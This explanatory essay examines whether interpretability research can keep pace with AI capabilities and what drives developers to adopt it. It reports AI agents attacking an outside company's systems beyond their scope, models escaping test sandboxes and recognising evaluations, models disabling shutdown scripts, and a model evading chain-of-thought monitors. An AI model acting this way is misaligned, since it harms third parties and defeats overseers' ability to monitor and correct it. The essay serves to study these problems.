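# Can interpretability keep pace with AI capabilities, and what would get developers to use it?

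## What is interpretability, and what would it mean for it to keep pace?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model, to explain or predict what the model does. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each is a neural network, a very large set of simple arithmetic units (neurons) arranged in layers that pass numbers to one another. Researchers in one branch, mechanistic interpretability, try to reverse-engineer the computations a network has learned.

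The field exists because developers do not know how their own models reach an answer. A developer can print out every number in the network, but no person wrote those numbers. The developer chooses an overall design, a body of training text and a training algorithm, and the algorithm then adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the network predicts text well. During this process, the network develops its own methods for tasks such as translating French or doing addition. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says these strategies arrive "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

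In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic (the company that makes Claude), contrasts language models with ordinary software. A delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. But when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can explain in comparable detail why it chose one word over another. Amodei says such systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he takes from Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who started one of the first systematic programmes of mechanistic interpretability.

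### Activations, features, circuits and probes

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains them with an imaginary model that has three neurons. Researchers give it many texts about cats and average each neuron's activations. The averages might be 0.8, 0 and 0.35. Those three numbers define a direction in a space with three axes, one per neuron. If the activations on a new text point in nearly the same direction, the text probably has to do with cats.

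This kind of detector is called a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to pick out one property. The same method works in real models, which have thousands of axes. But a probe gives only a shallow understanding of the model. A cat probe doesn't show how the model would work through a hard veterinary question, and it may miss cats in contexts the researchers did not think to include, such as metaphors.

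A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept a person can name. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that became active when the bridge came up in English, Japanese, Chinese or Greek. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a feature. When Anthropic strengthened this one, Amodei recounts, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is decent evidence that the pattern helps produce the model's text rather than merely accompanying it.

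In early image-recognition networks, some features had a neuron of their own. Researchers found, for example, a car-detecting neuron that drew on wheel-detecting ones. In language models, most single neurons seem to respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. In one example, a network had five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five,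 as the corners of a pentagon.

This arrangement makes the features interfere with one another. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 of full strength (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each of its two neighbours, and at about −0.81 on the other two features. The network can set the negative values to zero, but the positive ones remain. This interference does little harm as long as the features rarely occur together.

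The tradeoff improves a great deal with more dimensions, because a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *n*. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), the conditions are that far fewer features are active at any moment than there are neurons, and that there are far fewer neurons than features in total. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what carries over from toy models to large ones. But if large models do work this way, reading their neurons one by one will not explain much about them. This is why researchers are interested in sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

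A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out a step of the computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. They traced which features had influenced which, and found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. The answer would not have changed in that way if the model had memorised the sentence, though they also found some shortcut reasoning alongside this two-step reasoning.

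All these are white-box methods, meaning they use the model's internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) includes weights (the numbers set during training), activations and gradients (which measure how a small change in one number would alter the result) among those internals. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs. The outputs include a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer.

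A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong even when the answer is right. Claude can add 36 and 59 correctly without writing out any steps, and if a user asks how, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anthropic looked inside the model and instead found two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. Someone reading only Claude's text could not have known that the explanation was wrong.

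Black-box tests still have the advantage of needing no theory of how the model works. Their results are also faithful to how the system behaves in practice, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues, while an explanation of a circuit may not be.

### Amodei's race

Amodei's essay, published on 24 April 2025, is the classic statement of the worry that interpretability will arrive too late. Gülen (2025) reported on it the next day in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, whose title takes its date from the essay.

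The argument starts from a weakness of behavioural testing, which is that good behaviour in a test proves little about whether a model is deceitful. Amodei compares the method to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. The answer may be worth something, but nobody should rely on it. He adds that the debate over such dangers has stalled because models are opaque. Nobody can catch a model in the middle of a deceitful thought, so people who believe in the dangers have only theoretical arguments, and sceptics can fairly ask for evidence. He conceded at the time that there was no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world conditions, and thought interpretability was the most likely way to find it.

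Dario Amodei wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, from a tendency to lie to the weak points that let users trick a model out of its safeguards. Because of recent work on circuits, he would "bet strongly" that the field gets there within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts are right, such systems could arrive three to nine years before the scan. To narrow that gap, he proposed more research, light transparency laws and export controls on chips. Anthropic's own goal was interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, at least three years earlier than his forecast for the scan.

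These are the judgements of one executive, who openly wrote that his company hoped to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. The goal is also loose. Amodei did not say what share of problems counts as "most" or how often a tool must succeed to be reliable, so it may be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met it. He also did not see the race as all or nothing, since every advance lets developers diagnose somewhat more.

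By Anthropic's own account, the capability half of the forecast is still roughly on schedule. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) calls it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams. The black-box alternative to interpretability, reading a model's chain of thought, may be getting less useful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for someone reading the chain of thought to check.

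Amodei wants developers to treat interpretability as a hidden exam, an independent check on a model whose training may have taught it only to look well behaved. A footnote to the essay adds that the check loses its independence if developers train the model to pass it. Astral Codex Ten explains how this happens. If training penalises activations along the known cat direction but still rewards tasks for which the concept of a cat is useful, it will tend to move the concept to another direction, where the old probe won't find it. Even without training on the scans directly, a developer who repeatedly adjusts a model in response to them gradually makes the check less independent.

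### Three meanings of keeping pace

"Keeping pace" can refer to coverage, reliability or timeliness, and the evidence for one often says little about the others.

Coverage is how much of a model's computation researchers can explain. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues (2026) extracted up to 34 million features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Out of a billion, 34 million would be around 3 per cent, but the billion is a guess and nobody knows the true number. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from tracing circuits for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those prompts they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

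In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, gave a far more hopeful count. In 2023 he had managed to interpret 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of these neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The result is preliminary, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

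Reliability is how often the tools find a flaw that is there and how rarely they raise a false alarm. Good coverage does not guarantee it. Nanda's other worry about Cammarata's count, according to the Hindustan Times, is that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The example is presumably absurd on purpose, but it illustrates how somebody could label both neurons correctly and still miss the plan.

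To measure reliability, researchers need models whose flaws they already know. Anthropic ran an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams looked for it. More than one team found it, some of them with interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose unintentionally.

Timeliness is whether the analysis is finished before the model is released. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of using interpretability in a way that adds "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". The company had only moderate confidence in this part of the plan and saw a risk of the techniques "taking longer than initial release dates" on new frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of capability (Anthropic, *Previous goals*, 2026).

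The Dallas circuit shows how interpretability can succeed on coverage but fail on timeliness. For that one prompt, researchers identified the intermediate step and confirmed it by experiment, which is about as good as explanations of language models get. But in March 2025 Anthropic estimated that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words. Models now write chains of thought thousands of words long. At the same rate per word, analyzing a single long answer would take a person hundreds of hours. A probe gives a reading almost immediately but explains very little.

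### Four degrees of adoption

A finished tool protects people only once a developer runs it on its own models, and adoption varies in how much the developer's decisions depend on the results. The lowest degree of adoption is research, where a company's scientists study a model but no decision depends on what they find. The Dallas experiment is an example, in a study published five months after Claude 3.5 Haiku was released.

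The tool has to do more in a release audit. Investigators use it, usually before release, to look for unwanted goals or tendencies, and the findings go into the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic built a probe for Claude Mythos Preview to detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the model has this awareness. By October 2026, Anthropic could say that all its recent system cards contained evidence from interpretability.

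A tool used on live traffic flags or blocks what it finds while customers use the model. In the last degree of use, a finding leads the developer to change or stop a release by retraining the model, restricting it or holding it back. This degree is the hardest for outsiders to verify, because a company can report a result in a system card without revealing whether it would have acted differently had the result been worse. The degrees also don't form a strict sequence. A company might run a probe on every customer request and ignore interpretability when it decides what to ship.

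Pace and adoption are linked because each use of interpretability requires a different kind of progress. Researchers can work with slow tools that explain a quarter of what they try. An auditor needs an answer before the launch date, and a live monitor must produce one for every request at a price the company will accept. To stop a release, a tool must be reliable enough that executives will give up revenue based on its results, and a high rate of false alarms could be as damaging as a missed flaw. Adoption also affects progress, since using the tools on real products shows researchers where they break and gives companies a reason to pay for better ones.

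Adoption can also stall or reverse for reasons unrelated to the quality of the tools. On 19 October 2026, Anthropic retired the goal under which it had promised alignment assessments, while it considered which alignment goals work best. In the same update, it called interpretability an important part of those assessments. The assessments may well continue, but the roadmap no longer includes a date or a standard for them.

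## How wide is the gap between what models can do and what is understood about them?

Researchers know roughly how fast models are improving, but much less about how fast their understanding of those models is improving, because interpretability has no agreed way to measure progress.

The most widely used measure of capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own. METR records how long each of a set of tasks takes a skilled person, then works out the length of task that a model completes half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

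In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The January figures implied that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. The 89-day figure may be slightly too fast, since METR corrected its modelling in March and some recent values fell by up to 20 per cent. Later, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using a stricter horizon at which the model must succeed 80 per cent of the time, and Anthropic gave a figure of roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (2026).

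METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't reliably measure how far the strongest models exceed that limit.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many standard tests into a single index. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scores 150 on this index and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, scores 167. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch finds for the period since September 2024, so progress on this index over the last year was fast but fairly steady. The same progress appears as repeated doubling in METR's hours but as a similar number of points each year on Epoch's index, so any statement that models have become "eight times" more capable depends on the scale used.

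Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model (the two names refer to one model with different safeguards) took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. It also reports that the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. One involved a calculation that physicists had attempted in 2003 and found too laborious to finish, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). These are the company's own claims about its product, but they give some sense of what a horizon beyond 16 hours might involve.

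Outsiders may also never get to examine the most capable models. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. The sample is small, and only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, but a later case partly fits the prediction. According to thezvi's review of the Mythos 5.2 system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR recently assessed a separate internal Anthropic model that is close to Mythos 5.2 in capability. If keeping such models internal becomes normal, outside researchers could understand every public model well and still not understand the most capable ones.

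### What interpretability can count

Features are the simplest thing to count, and counting them gave the rough figure of 3 per cent for Claude 3 Sonnet. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, slightly fewer than the 34 million for Sonnet. The lower count doesn't mean that coverage fell, because the Sonnet features all came from one layer, while the Haiku features covered all its layers. More importantly, researchers choose the size of the feature dictionary before they train it. They could train one twice as large and understand the model no better, so the count mostly reflects the size they chose.

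Researchers can explain about a quarter of prompts for Haiku. This share is closer to what people want to know, though Lindsey and colleagues called it difficult to quantify precisely. Knowing how they arrive at an explanation helps in interpreting the figure.

They first build a replacement model, which swaps the original neurons for features that people can often interpret. They run a prompt through it and trace which features influenced which others. The resulting graph is usually too complicated to read, so they keep only the most important parts and group related features by hand. Finally, they test the graph's predictions on the original model, as they did with the Dallas prompt.

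Something gets lost at nearly every step. The replacement doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so the researchers fill in the difference with error terms that nobody can interpret. They also copy the model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between words, without explaining where those patterns come from. The grouping by hand is subjective, and the researchers decided which prompts to try and which explanations were satisfying. The figure of a quarter therefore doesn't measure how much of Haiku's computation they understood. That share is probably much lower, since even their successful explanations were far from complete.

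One of their examples shows a further problem. They gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it write a rhyming second line, which it ended with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed these features at the line break, the ending changed, but suppressing them at other points had no effect. This is good evidence that the model had planned its rhyme.

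But they found such features in only about half of the poems they looked at. They could not tell whether Haiku wrote the other half without planning or planned them using features that the replacement model did not contain. This ambiguity hardly matters for rhymes, but it would matter if they were looking for a plan to deceive someone. A developer who wants to release a model needs to know that certain mechanisms are absent, and a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of absence when the tool misses an unknown share of the model's mechanisms. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) calls the problem of making credible claims that dangerous mechanisms are absent "currently largely unsolved", even for models whose weights are public.

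Other counts, including Cammarata's estimate for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, are more encouraging, but they also measure how many parts have a label. There is no natural way to convert any of these numbers into hours of human work or points on Epoch's index.

One could also measure effort instead of results. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that every frontier developer now has a team working out what its own AI is doing. Google DeepMind released what was then the largest open set of interpretability tools in December 2025. This is real investment, although the teams may still be too small for the task. *Behind the Curtain* also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic. He wrote in September 2026 that alignment auditing "is starting to get really hard", and that auditors would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability, to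 keep up. This is one person's impression, but he is better placed than most to notice, and he has no obvious reason to make his own team's work look inadequate.

### The cost of a delay

Even a method that works perfectly in the laboratory takes time to reach practice, and models improve in the meantime. If capability doubles every *D* months and a method takes *L* months to get from its first results to regular use, capability will double *L*/*D* times in that period, increasing by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*).

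If *D* is four months, a delay of a year allows three doublings, or a factor of 8. A delay of two years allows six doublings, or a factor of 64. In METR's terms, researchers might develop a tool on a model with a one-hour horizon and, two years later, find themselves using it on a model with a 64-hour horizon. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Capability doubles every | Factor after a 12-month delay | Factor after a 24-month delay |
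|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16 | 256 |
| 4 months | 8 | 64 |
| 7 months | about 3 | about 11 |

The first row is close to METR's January estimate for the period since 2024, and the last row to its estimate for the period since 2019. Halving the doubling time squares the factor, so a one-year delay would give a factor of 64 if the doubling time were two months.

Whether the doubling time is about to shrink is disputed. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that the company's measures did not show AI causing a sustained twofold acceleration in its pace of development. METR later estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and potentially by as much as 3, according to thezvi, who argues that this leaves Anthropic unable to rule out a large acceleration with any confidence. The figures of two and 1.9 are close, and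 they concern different models. Dividing four months by 1.9 would not give the new doubling time, because the measured trend already includes some of the help that AI gives researchers. If AI sped up interpretability work by just as much, *L* would shrink along with *D*, and the factor, which depends only on their ratio, would stay the same.

The calculation illustrates a delay, but it doesn't measure how much harder models have become to interpret. A time horizon describes the tasks a model can finish, and a model with a horizon eight times as long need not have eight times as many features or circuits that are eight times as complex. Some methods may transfer to the new model with little extra work. Others could fail completely because of one change in how models work, even if the horizon barely changed. The apparent size of the gap also depends on the scale. On Epoch's index, a one-year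 delay is a gap of about 14 points and a two-year delay about 28, which sounds much less alarming than factors of 8 and 64 in time horizon.

The formula also assumes that the method stays the same during a delay, although researchers normally keep improving it. Still, it seems right that when capability grows exponentially, the second year of a delay does more damage than the first.

### Written reasoning is becoming less revealing

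So far developers have had a partial substitute for looking inside models, which is reading their chains of thought. After OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company, during a test in July 2026, investigators could see what had gone wrong without needing a sparse autoencoder. As VandeHei and Allen recount, they read the reasoning of one agent, which had noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, that the task was impossible and that its peers were attacking anyway, and had concluded that the agents should continue.

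The same incident showed a limit of the method, which is that even perfectly legible reasoning can be more than people have time to read. METR's investigators counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and admitted delegating much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Legibility is getting worse in at least one leading model. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several of his colleagues were among the co-authors of a mid-2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". A little over a year later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. Astra scored significantly lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for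 most output lengths. A model that writes less gives a monitor less to work with, but if Astra does worse even at similar lengths, brevity can't be the whole explanation.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and is better at controlling what it writes there. Forkast puts that control at 16.1 per cent for Sol and 60.9 per cent for Astra, and calls the increase an improvement, which it would be in most contexts. But a chain of thought is useful as evidence largely because the model doesn't tailor it to the reader, so the better a model can shape its reasoning on request, the less a monitor can infer from reasoning that looks innocent.

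Most of OpenAI's evidence comes from adversarial tests, in which the testers instruct Astra to evade monitoring. The monitors can miss things under those conditions, which shows that Astra is able to evade them but not that it does so unprompted. OpenAI also found no sign of the model hiding reasoning inside ordinary text, and concludes that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This is presumably because the model has to write down its steps on a hard task, where a monitor can see them.

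Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 depends less on written reasoning than its predecessors did, which weakens this reassurance. If other models follow, they will need little written reasoning for increasingly hard tasks, and OpenAI's limit on the risk will shift to include those tasks.

OpenAI's main counterargument is that Astra behaves better than Sol, so a monitor should have less to catch. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. This large sample of fairly ordinary work usefully complements the adversarial tests. But if the flagging relied on the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from Astra revealing less. OpenAI takes the trend seriously and concludes that the results reinforce the need for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

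The cause of the decline is less clear. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers several times so that the model can do more computation before it writes the next word. Forkast blames this design for making Astra's reasoning less legible. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less sure that looping had made Astra itself harder to monitor. They worried more that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. His proposal assumes that legibility is partly a design choice that developers could agree to protect.

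### Models that recognise a test

Behavioural tests, the other main black-box method, are also getting harder to interpret. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, and that Anthropic thinks this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Anthropic also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested but did not say so. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*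 (cheema, 2026), a critical post that reports these figures, argues that the system card's wording leaves unclear how common such awareness really is. Its more serious criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed test environment, that it had deliberately weakened. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. This decline may mean that the newer models are much better behaved, or that they are better at spotting this kind of test.

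The other figures suggest that awareness does not explain all of the improvement. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness scores, but Opus 5.5 went outside the sandbox in only 3.3 per cent of scenarios, about a sixth of the rate for Mythos 5.1. This comparison is rough because the scores and the escape rates come from different tests, but it makes it likely that a good part of the improvement is real. Nobody can say how large a part without an estimate of the effect of awareness.

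The awareness scores also count in favour of interpretability. By November 2026, Anthropic was applying white-box tools to whole audit transcripts rather than single short prompts, and comparing the results across four models. These results probably explain much less about how a model works than a traced circuit does, but they give auditors evidence that the transcripts alone would not.

### Horvitz and West's warning

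In June 2026, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, warned about this gap in an editorial in the journal *Science*. According to Tech Xplore's *Human understanding of AI can’t keep up with its advancement, researchers say* (2026), they argue that AI is beginning to advance faster than people's understanding of it, while AI's understanding of human behaviour is expanding. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* gives some of their reasons, including that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems independently and can model human fear, uncertainty and the need to belong.

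Both observations are about what AI can do. They give a reason to expect a widening gap, since people who play a smaller part in designing a system will probably know less about why it works. But supporting the warning's claim that the gap is already widening would also require measurements of understanding at two different times, and the grounds that TechRadar lists include none.

Human understanding of AI is plausibly growing more slowly than capability. Hubinger's remark supports this, but the available counts of features and prompts can't establish it. TechRadar also describes understanding as shrinking, which is hard to accept if it means that people know less than they did. In 2022, researchers were demonstrating superposition in networks with a handful of features, and three years later they were tracing multi-step reasoning in a commercial model.

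The evidence of an actual loss is better for chains of thought, because OpenAI gave two successive models the same kind of test and the newer one did worse. Interpretability researchers could make a similar comparison by agreeing in advance on what counts as a satisfactory explanation, then trying to explain each new model's responses to the same set of prompts. A fall in the share of responses they could explain would be much stronger evidence of a widening gap than a count of features or a doubling time.

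## Why have leading teams turned from complete understanding to practical tools?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both set out to reverse-engineer language models completely, but they now prioritize narrower safety problems. DeepMind's interpretability team announced the change in December 2025, and Anthropic's followed in December 2026. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the main tool of the original plan, had often done worse than much simpler methods on practical tasks. Meanwhile, models had started to misbehave in ways that needed to be explained quickly. Not everyone agrees with the change, and Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay has given supporters of the original plan new hope.

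### The original plan

The plan begins with a large amount of ordinary text. Researchers run it through a language model, record the activations at one layer, and train an SAE to rewrite them as combinations of features. For each set of activations *x*, one half of the SAE (the encoder) calculates a strength for every feature in the dictionary, and most of these strengths should be zero. The other half (the decoder) multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, *x̂*. In the simplest version, training adjusts both halves to make this loss as small as possible:

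loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The first term, the reconstruction error, is the squared distance between the real activations and the SAE's version of them. The second, a sparsity penalty, is the sum of the strengths *f* of all *n* features, multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features at once to copy the activations, and no single feature would have to mean anything.

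Suppose an SAE could reconstruct the same activations either with two features of total strength 1.5 and an error of 0.10, or with six features of total strength 2.5 and an error of 0.02. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.25 and 0.27, so training favours the two features. If λ is 0.05, the losses are 0.175 and 0.145, so training favours the six. The features that researchers find therefore depend partly on the λ they choose.

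The formula does not measure whether features are meaningful. Researchers hoped that sparse features would be meaningful anyway, because any one passage of text is about only a few things. This hope looked justified when Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried the method on a very small, single-layer language model. They extracted more than 4,000 features from 512 neurons, including features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human evaluator found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons, without knowing which were which.

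Researchers then name each feature by collecting the passages on which it is strongest and looking for what those passages have in common. When there are millions of features, they give this work to another language model. They can check a name by testing how well it predicts where else the feature will be active.

Then they work out how the features combine into circuits, like the one behind the answer to the Dallas prompt. If researchers could do this for every feature, they could explain the whole model. They could then find the circuits responsible for dishonesty or bias and redesign them, the practical promise described in Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*. They could also trust a search that found no hidden goal, because no part of the model would be left unexplained.

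### How sparse autoencoders fell short

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. It judged them mainly by their reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, and it found designs that reduced this error. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team admits that it did not know how useful this improvement was. Perfect reconstruction would be fantastic but seems highly unrealistic, and nobody could say how small the error had to be for an SAE to be good enough for any particular purpose.

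The team learned more by testing SAEs on practical tasks. It built probes from a few SAE features instead of the raw activations. An ordinary probe can learn quirks of its training examples, but one limited to a few meaningful features should be less prone to this. The team therefore predicted that SAE probes would do better on kinds of text absent from the training data. The prediction was mostly wrong, and the ordinary probes did better. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. János Kramár and his colleagues on the team reported these results in March 2025 in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*.

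DeepMind's team mentions an exception, a study in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, although even there they did worse when all the text was in English.

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests methods for steering a model's output towards a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt or fine-tuning the model (training it a little further) often worked better than interpretability methods. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than even simple baselines, according to the notes to *Methodological disaster zone*, a rap about the field. The rap also makes fun of SAE training for being more art than science.

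Success at steering a model with prompts matters less for safety than it may seem, because a prompt works only if the model goes along with it. Telling a model not to suspect a test, for example, won't stop it from suspecting one. SAEs weren't the best method for that problem either. Anthropic's best method for suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was to subtract a single direction from the model's activations. Researchers had found that direction by comparing just one pair of contrasting prompts.

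These comparisons favour the simpler methods in one respect. Researchers train a probe on examples of the thing they want to detect, while an SAE receives no such examples. The SAE unsurprisingly does worse at finding something its users could already describe. It should do better than a probe at finding things that nobody thought to look for.

In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers investigated why a model that learns to give bad advice on one subject can start behaving badly on others. After they trained GPT-4o on incorrect car-maintenance advice, it answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank. Using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), they found a set of "misaligned persona" features that were more active in the misbehaving models. Strengthening one of these features made the model behave worse,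 and weakening it made the model behave better. Google DeepMind similarly found SAEs powerful for discovery, but concluded that someone who already knows what to study will usually do better by collecting examples of it.

For complete reverse-engineering, the errors are a more serious problem than the lost comparisons. A larger SAE captures concepts that a smaller one left in its error term, and DeepMind's team sees no sign of the error going away. Good scores for feature names also don't show that the features play any part in a computation the model learned. SAEs trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can get similar scores to SAEs trained on real models.

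DeepMind's team lists other obstacles. Models may spread features over several layers as well as several neurons. They also show self-repair, in which other components compensate when researchers switch one off, so an experiment can make an important component look unimportant. And models increasingly work through long series of steps, using tools and responding to the results, a process far more complicated than choosing one word. Chris Olah has said that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

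### DeepMind's pragmatic interpretability

The DeepMind team responded by starting from problems instead of methods. In what it calls pragmatic interpretability, a project begins with a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping models from acting differently during tests. Researchers usually can't measure progress towards this goal directly because it concerns future models, so they choose a proxy task they can measure on a current model. For example, they might test whether they can suppress the effect of evaluation awareness in a model that clearly has it.

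The team also accepts proxy tasks that can test understanding, such as searching a model for a planted flaw, as in Anthropic's exercise. Any prediction that could turn out to be wrong qualifies too. For instance, someone who claims to know why a model is deceptive should be able to name a small change to the prompt that will stop the deception. The team recommends that researchers exploring out of curiosity look for such a task after about two weeks and normally move on if they can't find one.

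The team also wants researchers to try the simplest methods first. It studied a test in which a model solving maths problems is told that it will be shut down before it finishes, and can disable the shutdown script. Some models disabled the script even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown, which looks like a self-preservation instinct. White-box methods were hard to apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the researchers first read its chain of thought. They found that the model was confused about whether the maths or the shutdown took priority. When they told it that the shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied.

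This is a good argument for reading the chain of thought before training an SAE. But it applies only while the chain of thought is readable and accurately reflects the model's reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra's became harder to monitor less than a year later. The research group Palisade also found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

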